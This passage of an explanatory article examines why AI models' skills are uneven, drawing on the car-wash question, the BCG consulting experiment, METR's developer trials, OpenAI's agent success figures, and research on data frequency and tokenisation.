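# The jagged frontier of AI capability: why models excel at some tasks and fail at similar ones

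## What it means for AI skills to be uneven

Artificial intelligence systems have a different spread of skills from people. One model can do expert work on a task and then fail at another that most people find easier, which researchers call jaggedness. Metz (2026) gives two examples in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. In the summer of 2025, systems built by Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A few months later, when Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive, they told him to walk.

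Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that take in text (and often images) and produce text. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, much of it from the internet, and picks up facts, languages and styles of argument. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training makes outputs that earn a reward more likely and those that don't less likely. For example, a model might work through thousands of mathematics problems and receive a reward for each right answer. Researchers test what a trained model can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring answers, so that anyone can compare models with each other or with people.

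### The car-wash question

Weeraman's question became famous in a slightly different form. In February 2026, a user posting as Kévin on the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. All four recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to this post and describes the long argument that followed on the forum Hacker News. Some commenters there connected it with the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research about how a program can tell which of the countless unstated facts about a situation matter to the task.

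Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, ran the question more carefully for Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models through one gateway. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 correctly chose to drive. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. The wrong answers focused on the short distance. Two of Perplexity's models chose driving on the first try, but on the bizarre grounds that walking pollutes more because it burns calories and producing food uses energy. Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the same forced choice, and only 71.5% said drive, so the question is easy, but not quite as easy as the jokes about it imply. Seven of the models beat the human figure.

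By mid-2026 the leading models were answering the original wording correctly. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, an undated poll, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 all chose to drive. Each model voted only once, so this is weak evidence. Claude Fable 5 also described the item as a classic trick question, which suggests that discussion of it had reached the training data. But in a wider poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, also undated, 22 of 35 models chose to walk, including the small GPT-5.4 Mini.

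A right answer to one famous question leaves open whether a model takes account of the unstated requirement or merely favours driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated the two with pairs of scenarios. In one version of each scenario a hidden requirement applies; in the other, a tiny edit removes it, as when a couch too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. Let p_A be the probability that a model picks the option the requirement demands when the requirement applies, and p_R the probability that it picks that same option when the requirement is gone. Their measure, selectivity, is

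S = p_A − p_R.

Selectivity is 0 for a model that always plays safe and 1 for a perfect model. GPT-5.4 had a high p_A of 0.92, but its p_R was 0.31, so its selectivity was only 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, which is somewhat inflated because their ratings also determined which scenarios stayed in the test. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the raters.

The models were still weakest on items like the car-wash question, in which some object has to be at the destination. Pooled over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 on these items and between 0.92 and 1.00 on other kinds of requirement. On average, the models chose to drive 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Li and colleagues collected these answers in July 2026, though from models somewhat older than the four that agreed in Opper's poll.

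They also examined how the mistake arises, using seven models whose internal probabilities anyone can read. For a distance d they computed s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive), which is positive when the model gives walking the higher probability. For a trip to a car wash, s should be negative at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near, but the curve was shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car counted as one factor to weigh against the short distance, when it should have decided the answer by itself.

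The relevant fact is often available to a model even when it fails at the task. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and that include numbers inviting a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. Yet in cases where a model had noticed the problem and complied anyway, it could often supply the fact when asked about it on its own. Wu and colleagues kept the requests that made a strong model fail, so the percentages don't measure how often models fall into such traps in ordinary use.

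Driving itself offers a better contrast for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In the same month, September 2026, *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (Gault, 2026) described how three engineers gave general-purpose models control of a car's steering, accelerator and brakes on a small cone course in a parking lot. Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol drove a few metres and did not finish. GPT-6 Astra completed the course after a lot of troubleshooting. A stunt on one course is a poor basis for estimating how well models drive, but an ordinary driver would find the course trivial.

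### From Moravec's observation to "jagged intelligence"

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of gap in 1988. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) summarises his finding that high-level reasoning needed relatively little computation and low-level perception needed a great deal, so a machine could be superhuman at reasoning and struggle with perception. This observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, fits the parking lot well but the car-wash question less well, because that question is posed entirely in text and the model has nothing to see or steer. Language models are uneven even across tasks that Moravec's account suggests should be easy for machines.

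The word "jagged" entered the discussion with a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven colleagues, based on an experiment with management consultants using AI. They described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about as difficult. O'Toole (2026) traces the later term "jagged intelligence" in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted that he had come up with the term for models that solve complex mathematics problems but stumble over silly ones. His example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. Metz credits Karpathy with coining the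 term, but O'Toole thinks the paper probably inspired it.

The frontier in the consulting paper separates tasks where AI help improves people's work from tasks where it worsens it, so it depends on the people as much as on the model. Karpathy, by contrast, was writing about the model alone. In 2025 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, used the phrase "artificial jagged intelligence", a play on "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for a system as broadly capable as a person.

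### Three things the word describes

The term has since spread further. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik et al., 2026) lists five kinds of jaggedness in the research literature, including cases where a larger model does worse than a smaller one or where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. Most everyday uses of the term refer to an unusual profile, reversed difficulty or instability. People tend to treat these as the same thing, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

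A model has an unusual profile when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across many skills differs from the usual human pattern. To measure this, a researcher has to give the same tasks to the model and a specified group of people, then put the results on a common scale. Morris and colleagues propose a single number for the spread, the jaggedness index.

Karpathy's example shows reversed difficulty, in which the model solves a hard item and fails an easier one. Average scores can't reveal this pattern. Two models can both get 70% on a test, one by failing the hardest 30% of the questions and the other by failing questions regardless of difficulty, and only item-by-item results show the difference. Researchers also need to know how hard each item is for people, and intuition is a poor guide to that. For example, 71.5% of people said "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected.

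Instability means that the result changes when the input barely does. GPT-5.5 chose to drive in one Opper poll and to walk in another, where the question ran the two opening sentences together and spelled "carwash" as one word. The wording may not be the cause, because each poll records a single answer and models vary even when the prompt stays exactly the same. In Wunderlich's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose to drive in four runs out of ten. Measuring instability therefore requires running each wording many times, to separate the difference between wordings from the variation within each.

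*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports such results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a short set of reasoning instructions preceded the car-wash question, the model answered correctly in 20 of 20 runs, and then in 100 of 100. When the same instructions were inside two longer prompts of the kind commercial products use, it was correct in 6 of 20 runs with one and 0 of 20 with the other, drops too large to be due to chance.

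How stable a system's answers are is separate from how closely its mix of skills resembles a person's. A pocket calculator gives the same answer every time, but its skill profile is very unlike a human's. A model could also match people's average on every skill and still change its answers from one run to the next.

### Why the yardstick is human

In practice, we judge whether a model's skills are uneven by comparing them with human skills. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness inherently anthropocentric because a model looks jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses are alien to ours. Karpathy, quoted by Metz, says the unevenness is surprising because in people many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving ability are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. Someone who has watched a colleague do difficult mathematics can fairly assume that the colleague can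 also run an errand, but can't assume the same of a model.

People's skills are uneven too. Even the average of a large group has peaks and valleys, because some tasks are harder for people than others. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a model with a whole group and call it smooth if its peaks and valleys resemble the group's. By this definition, a model that fell short of people by the same margin on every task would be weak but not jagged.

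The definition rules out some evidence that looks relevant. Mathur and colleagues gave 30 versions of language models 155 open-ended science questions and counted how many distinct, coherent ideas each could produce. The stronger models varied more from question to question, producing many ideas on some and few on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on condensed matter physics and worse on nanoscience. But the study compared models only with each other. Working scientists would surely have more ideas on some questions than others too, and without their scores we can't tell whether the models' pattern is unusual.

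It also matters which people the model is compared with and under what conditions. Morris and colleagues suggest either a representative sample of adults, for whom data are easier to find, or a sample of experts, who are a better comparison when the concern is a skill such as hacking. Their basic method tests both the model and the people without tools, although in practice both would have search engines, calculators and other tools.

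A model's score can depend on how the test is set up. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small game-like puzzles without instructions. People can solve all of them, and ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before the release to set a baseline. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) notes that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results from September. In the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. With software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, it scored 99.9%, and in one run of this kind it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. One of the best-known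 gaps between models and people had therefore closed in about six months with the added software, but not in the standard set-up.

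## Workplace experiments on where AI helps and where it hurts

Test scores measure what a model can do alone. They are a poor guide to whether staff do better work with the model than without it, which is what an employer usually wants to know. A consultant may turn a model's mediocre draft into a good one, or may accept a wrong answer she would never have reached herself. The experiment behind the phrase "jagged technological frontier" compared people working with and without AI, and found that AI made their work much better on some tasks and much worse on others.

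### The consulting experiment

The experiment took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm that accepts about 1% of applicants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) analyses the results of 758 early-career consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants who don't manage others. The paper came out as a working paper in September 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026.

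Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to three groups. The control group worked without AI. The second group had GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, in the version available at the end of April 2023. The third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts. Using the model was optional, but 97.6% of those who had it used it at least once. The consultants also had an incentive to try hard, because BCG counted honest effort towards annual bonuses, withheld that credit from the bottom 5% and told supervisors about the top 20%.

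Each consultant worked on one of two projects. In one, 385 people completed 18 small tasks to develop a new shoe for a neglected market or sport. The tasks included proposing at least ten ideas, dividing the footwear market into segments, drafting a press release and writing an inspiring memo to employees. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the steps matched those their company takes from idea to launch. The tasks have no single right answer, so three business students graded each response from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

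In the other project, 373 people advised the chief executive of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential to grow. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked sufficient on its own, but details in the interviews changed what the numbers meant. GPT-4 failed to account for this and chose the wrong brand, even when given the instructions, the data and the interviews. The question had a right answer, and BCG consultants marked each recommendation as correct or incorrect.

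Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the shoe tasks "inside the frontier" and the brand case "outside" it. The averages were:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
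| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, AI helped by every measure. On average, consultants in the two AI groups completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. The speed figure covers only the first 17 tasks because the researchers made the last one very long so that nobody would finish early.

### How much better the shoe work was

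Graded quality rose by about 30% with GPT-4 alone and 34% with GPT-4 and the overview. The working paper, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), reported a gain of about 40%. Both versions give the same figures for speed and for tasks completed, so the difference must come from how quality was scored, not from a new experiment. The journal article doesn't explain the revision, but it shows how much the percentage depends on who grades the work.

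When designers with experience in footwear graded all 18 tasks, the gains were about 36% and 39%, close to the old figure. When GPT-4 graded them, the gains fell to 17% and 19%. The improvement in points was nearly as large, but GPT-4 gave the control group an average of 7.1, where the students had given 4.4, and the same number of points is a smaller percentage of a higher score. Designers who judged only the creativity of individual shoe ideas found gains of just 12% and 14%. All of these graders found that AI improved the work, but their estimates of how much differ by a factor of three, so little can be concluded from the difference between 32% and 40%.

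The gains also differed between consultants. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that people in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 31% and people in the top half by 11%. (The working paper had 43% and 17%.) AI may level out differences in skill, as many people have concluded from results like this, but this comparison is a weak test because it compares the scores of consultants who had AI with their own earlier scores on a different task. Some people land in the bottom half of a single test because they had a bad day, and they will tend to do better next time with or without AI. One would need the same split for the control group to know how much of the levelling was due to the model.

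### The brand case

On the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 were on average 19 percentage points less likely than the control group to recommend the correct brand. (The article's abstract describes this as "19% less likely", but the relative drop is about 23%.) Consultants with GPT-4 also spent less time on the case, 18% less with GPT-4 alone and 30% less with GPT-4 and the overview.

Oddly, the consultants who had been trained in prompting did worst on the brand case. They were correct 60% of the time, against 70.6% for the group with GPT-4 alone, although the training had helped slightly on the shoe tasks. A gap this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time if the training made no difference, so the evidence that it did harm is suggestive at best. But the training clearly didn't protect consultants from mistakes. People who knew how to get a fluent answer out of GPT-4 may have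 felt less need to check it, which would fit with how quickly they finished.

AI made recommendations more persuasive even when they were wrong. BCG consultants who had not taken part, along with business students, rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without being told which brand was correct. The average rating rose from 5.86 without AI to 6.90 with GPT-4 and 7.33 with both GPT-4 and the overview. Without AI, correct recommendations averaged 5.95 and wrong ones 5.33. Adding the estimated effect of AI to 5.33 gives about 7 for wrong recommendations written with GPT-4, well above the average for correct ones written without it. This estimate is rough because only about 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand. Still, a manager who judged these reports by how well they were argued would often have preferred the wrong one.

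### What follows from a task chosen to defeat the model

BCG and the researchers designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would fail at it. They wanted a task that consultants would do well but that nobody could solve by pasting the instructions into the model, and they tested and revised both projects several times before the experiment began. Since they had planned for GPT-4 to give bad advice on the brand case, the experiment's finding is what the consultants did with that advice.

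That finding is strong because access to the model was randomly assigned, and the control group's results show that about 85% of these people could solve the case unaided. They were working in their own field, on a case adapted from the kind BCG uses in job interviews, with their bonuses at stake. They were free to ignore GPT-4, but many followed it anyway. Dell'Acqua and colleagues connect this with automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system even when it is wrong, which psychologists were studying in the 1990s. They add that the bias may be harder to resist when the system is excellent at closely related tasks.

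The experiment doesn't measure how common tasks outside the frontier are. It included only one, a limitation noted in the article. The researchers also chose the 18 shoe tasks because GPT-4 did well on them, so those weren't a random sample of consulting work either. To estimate how much of a consultant's work lies outside the frontier, researchers would have to draw tasks at random from a normal month of consulting and run the comparison on each. The results therefore don't show that AI helps with 18 out of 19 consulting tasks, nor do they justify banning AI from strategy work.

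The claim that the two projects were equally difficult also rests on the judgement of the senior BCG staff who designed them to be similarly complex. There's no common scale for comparing an average grade of 4.4 out of 10 with an 84.5% chance of being right. The researchers registered their design and main analyses in advance, but the registration didn't include the idea of a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail.

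Another difficulty is that the researchers measured success differently in the two projects. Graders marked the shoe work for quality, while the brand case had a correct answer. Marks for coherence rose on the brand case too, even as the answers got worse. AI may therefore raise marks almost everywhere, with the harm visible only where there is a correct answer to check against. A grader might never have noticed an invented fact in a consultant's market segmentation for the shoe. The researchers brought in the footwear designers partly to address the worry that GPT-4's prose had fooled the graders. The designers' marks make it less likely that the shoe results were an illusion, but those marks were also opinions about quality.

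This leaves one comparison with the same person, project and time. Within the brand case, AI made the analysis worse and the presentation better. This is probably the experiment's best evidence that AI can both help and harm a single piece of work, as the article's definition of the frontier requires.

Where the frontier lay in 2023 is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 is several generations old, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model may bring any given task inside the frontier. Over-reliance is less likely to have gone away, because it depends on whether people can tell which tasks a model will get wrong. Other researchers have since modelled this question directly.

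### Support staff, law students and small businesses

Other experiments have found that the same kind of AI tool can help some people but do nothing for others, or even hurt them. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI made less skilled customer support staff more productive but barely helped the most skilled. Choi and Schwarcz (2024) gave AI to law students in exams. Students at the bottom of the class improved greatly, but those at the top did worse than they had without it.

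Otis and colleagues (2024) saw the opposite pattern in Kenya, where they gave small-business owners access to an AI adviser. They found no effect on average, but owners whose businesses were already doing well benefited from the advice, while those with struggling businesses tended to fare worse when they followed it.

AI may have narrowed the gap between call-centre workers but widened it between shopkeepers because the shopkeepers needed more judgement to use it well. Support staff deal with many similar enquiries, so a suggested reply is usually relevant and a beginner can simply use it. A shopkeeper has to decide what to ask and then judge whether general advice suits the shop, and someone who is good at running a business is probably better at both. If this explanation is right, the BCG consultants resembled the support staff when they worked on the shoe and the shopkeepers when they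 worked on the brand. It is a guess, since the studies differ in country, model, task and measure of success, and none of them isolated the effect of how much judgement the user needed.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, offer some broader support for it, though. They found that AI tends to bring larger gains when people create content than when they make decisions. The shoe tasks were mostly creation, while the brand case was a decision.

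The Kenyan result also complicates the idea of a frontier between tasks, because the same model's business advice was inside the frontier for some owners and outside it for others. A list of tasks that are safe to hand to AI would therefore need to specify the users for whom each task is safe.

### Experienced programmers

The researchers set the consultants' tasks, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial on work that people needed to do anyway. Sixteen experienced open-source developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, each of which would take an hour or two, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The trial ran from February to June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), the developers believed that AI had sped them up.

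Nobody designed these tasks to defeat a model, so the result is a better guide than the brand case to how often AI hurts. But the developers chose which tasks to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to risk having to do without AI. They also submitted neat, well-defined tasks and left out large open-ended ones, where AI might have saved more time. The trial may therefore have missed some of the work on which AI was most useful.

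That problem became much worse in the follow-up, which METR began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR then announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the data were an unreliable guide to the current effect. By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI, so they wouldn't join an experiment that might require them to, or wouldn't submit certain tasks to it.

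For the work that remained in the study, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% among developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect, but they are also compatible with a large one. METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher among the developers and tasks that dropped out.

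*An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year before, but that METR's data are "only very weak evidence" of how much. This seems right. The direction of the bias is fairly clear if developers refuse to give up AI on the tasks where it helps them most, but less clear if they refuse on the tasks where they only think it does. The first trial gives some reason to worry that these are not the same tasks.

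Surveys produce much larger estimates than experiments, but they don't settle how much AI helps. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times. Looking back, they estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved different people, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how far people's impressions had been from the measurements.

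A randomised trial of AI needs people to do the same kind of work with and without it. As a tool becomes useful for a task, people stop being willing to do that task without it, and the task disappears from the trial. The remaining tasks are weighted towards work on which AI makes little difference, so the average result will tend to understate the benefit.

### OpenAI's record of its own research agents

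Companies that build AI also gather evidence when their own staff hand work over to it. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by writing and running programs. On 18 November 2026, the company published figures on these agents in *Research acceleration*, a report subtitled "The jagged frontier", a phrase it uses mostly for what agents do without help.

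According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between 1 August and 18 October agents succeeded without human intervention at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (watching for problems while a new model trains). The estimate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

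OpenAI also grouped tasks by how long they would take a person:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The 25% result for inference code counts only tasks that agents finished by themselves, and the other 75% must include some that they finished after a person stepped in. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, is therefore too harsh in calling the 75% a failure rate. Such help is common. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", the company found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

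For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge from the agents' sessions whether each task had succeeded, and excluded every case where the outcome was uncertain. This could affect comparisons between tasks. It is usually much easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis was sound, so uncertain cases are unlikely to be spread evenly over different kinds of work. OpenAI had updated its method by November, so the two reports' figures shouldn't be compared directly.

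The agents' success rates of 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing serving code are very uneven, but without human scores for comparison, they don't establish that the agents are jagged. Engineers also find it hard to write fast, reliable serving code, and watching a training run for trouble may be more dull than difficult. Grouping tasks by the time a person needs gives a partial human comparison. The case for jaggedness would be much stronger if agents still did three times as well at monitoring as at serving code among tasks that take people equally long.

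The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers criticised the agents' research judgement in interviews and complained of "AI slop", meaning plausible but low-quality output. They credited people with the ideas that the company sampled from those behind the model GPT-6 Astra. Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. This suggests that agents with poor judgement are still very useful to people who can supply it. The division of work between people and agents isn't fixed, because interviewees said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

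Agents also do far worse on this everyday work than their benchmark results would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares two estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. The first, extrapolated from benchmark scores, is 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. That is 133 times the second, which he derives from OpenAI's internal data and which works out to about 12 minutes. When he limits the comparison to the models that OpenAI's staff had, the ratio is still 33.

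Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks, because a program must be able to mark each attempt as a success or failure, while real work is messier. This is surely part of the explanation. But people who build benchmarks usually check that the tasks have solutions, while a researcher can ask an agent for something that turns out to be impossible, or describe the task badly, so some of the gap may come from flawed requests. The ratios also depend on a long chain of extrapolation, so I trust their direction more than their size.

 

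Anthropic has published a comparable measure, by which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the ratings come partly from Claude itself. Because the definitions differ, an agent could lead a task by Anthropic's measure and still not count as successful in OpenAI's November figures if a person stepped in along the way.

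Uneven success also limits how much the agents speed up research overall. In its September report, OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. If a project required ten hours of monitoring and ten hours of writing serving code, agents that took over all of the monitoring but none of the coding would cut the researcher's work by only half.

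OpenAI warns against reading the rise from 23% to 46% as a pure gain in ability, because researchers may have changed what they delegate, EconoTimes reports. In a hypothetical case, researchers delegate only monitoring and serving code, and agents consistently succeed at 79% of the first and 25% of the second. Increasing monitoring from one task in ten to four in ten would then raise the overall success rate from about 30% to about 47%, without any improvement in the agents.

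The September report offers some evidence of such a shift. It found that agents' work on monitoring runs and technical help had grown notably between January and August. But researchers were also handing over more high-level and long-running tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. The agents' models improved a great deal over the same months, so at least some of the rise is probably real. OpenAI could find out how much by giving the March and October agents the same set of tasks.

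## How pretraining and model design produce uneven skills

GPT-4's skills were already uneven in 2023, before developers began training models on large numbers of problems with checkable answers. Pretraining and the way models take in and keep information must therefore explain part of the unevenness.

### Common skills come first

Predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills. To continue "2534 + 7261 =" a model needs arithmetic, and to continue a conversation between two physicists it needs some physics. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn such skills in indivisible chunks, which they called quanta, starting with the ones the data calls for most often. They assumed that frequency falls off as a power law, so that the kth most common skill helps with a share of predictions

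p_k ∝ k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive constant. Suppose a network needs some minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of the kth skill, so the last skill the network can learn, number n, is the one for which D·p_n = τ. This gives

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)).

With α = 0.4, the hundredth most common skill comes up in the data about 630 times less often than the most common one, and learning ten times as many skills takes about 25 times as much data.

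Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to tell whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks were all equally hard, but some appeared far more often than others. Networks with more data learned more subtasks, roughly from most to least common. Average error fell smoothly, while success on any one subtask came quite suddenly. Partway through this progression, a network could solve one subtask and fail another that was equally hard, just because the second was rarer.

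In real language models of different sizes, Michaud and colleagues found that most predictions improved at several sizes instead of in one jump, presumably because they draw on several skills at once. The order in which models learn skills also depends on more than frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast error falls during training, and proposed a "domino" model in which finishing one skill starts the learning of the next. Studies reviewed in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) found that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A model may therefore learn a rare skill late because the skill is rare, because the model hasn't yet learned its component skills, or both.

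### Probable answers are easier

Frequency also matters within a single task. A shift cipher moves each letter of a message a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so the same steps decode any message. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that a system trained mainly to guess the next word would still decode probable messages more accurately. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one.

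A year later the same team repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to improve its step-by-step reasoning. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*).

They also compared common versions of a task with rare ones. For example, shifting letters by 13 places is common online, while shifting them by 12 is rare. Earlier models did much worse on the rare versions, while o1's reasoning helped it do about equally well on both. But the gap came back when the items got harder. With less probable messages, o1 was better at shifts of 13 than of 12. When every word in a list began with the letter i, it was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Even where accuracy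 was nearly the same, as with acronyms made from words' first or second letters, o1 wrote far more hidden reasoning for the rare version.

McCoy and colleagues suggested code as a remedy, and models that can run it have less need to decode a cipher by reasoning. Newer tests provide weaker evidence that models still lean towards the usual answer. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, many of which need only elementary mathematics. But people also do badly on counterintuitive probability.

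Huxiu's *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes a game in which models drew pictures for other models to guess. The models scored between 70 and 87 on ordinary words and at most 34 on odd ones. None correctly guessed a drawing of a cat cleaning up after a person, and most were wrong about a drawing of a mouse chasing a cat. People would probably find the odd ones harder too, but the test didn't include human players.

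### The chess games in GPT-4's training data

Developers choose the training data, so they can also make a rare skill common in it. Karpathy gave an example on 20 April 2026 at Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), a conference for company founders and AI researchers. According to the transcript in Sequoia's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he said that GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, and that many people took this for general progress. He attributed the improvement to "a huge amount of chess data" that went into pretraining because someone at OpenAI decided to add it. He said he had seen this on the internet and didn't claim inside knowledge.

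Willison (2024) quotes a December 2023 OpenAI paper, which states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written out as lists of moves. OpenAI selected the games for quality, including only those between players rated 1800 or higher, which is roughly the level of a strong club player. Willison thinks these games explain why, as of November 2024, no other company's models had shown any talent for chess. That seems likely, but the quoted passage doesn't give the amount of chess data or compare GPT-4 with a version trained without it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

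Karpathy argued more broadly that users get a model without a manual and have to find out by trial which skills its developer happened to train, whether through pretraining data or later rewards.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

Plenty of data on a skill is of limited use if the model's input hides what the skill depends on. Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each with a number. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that modern models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that builds chunks of text according to how often they occur. "Strawberry" may reach a model as one token or a few, and the token numbers don't show how many r's the word has. A person can count them by looking at the word, but the model can only know the number if it has learned the spelling from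 its training data.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) tested this explanation by adding spelling information to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside a model and is adjusted during training. The added information covered the token's first 16 bytes (in plain English, its first 16 letters) and their order. Models with this change, from 40 million to 800 million parameters, were better at spelling than well-tuned models without it, and could count the r's in "strawberry". They also improved on standard benchmarks, which suggests that having to work out spellings indirectly had hurt their performance on other tasks. Models can learn spelling without the change if they have enough data, but less efficiently, which may be why even the largest models failed the strawberry question for years before they began to get it right.

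### What models miss in images

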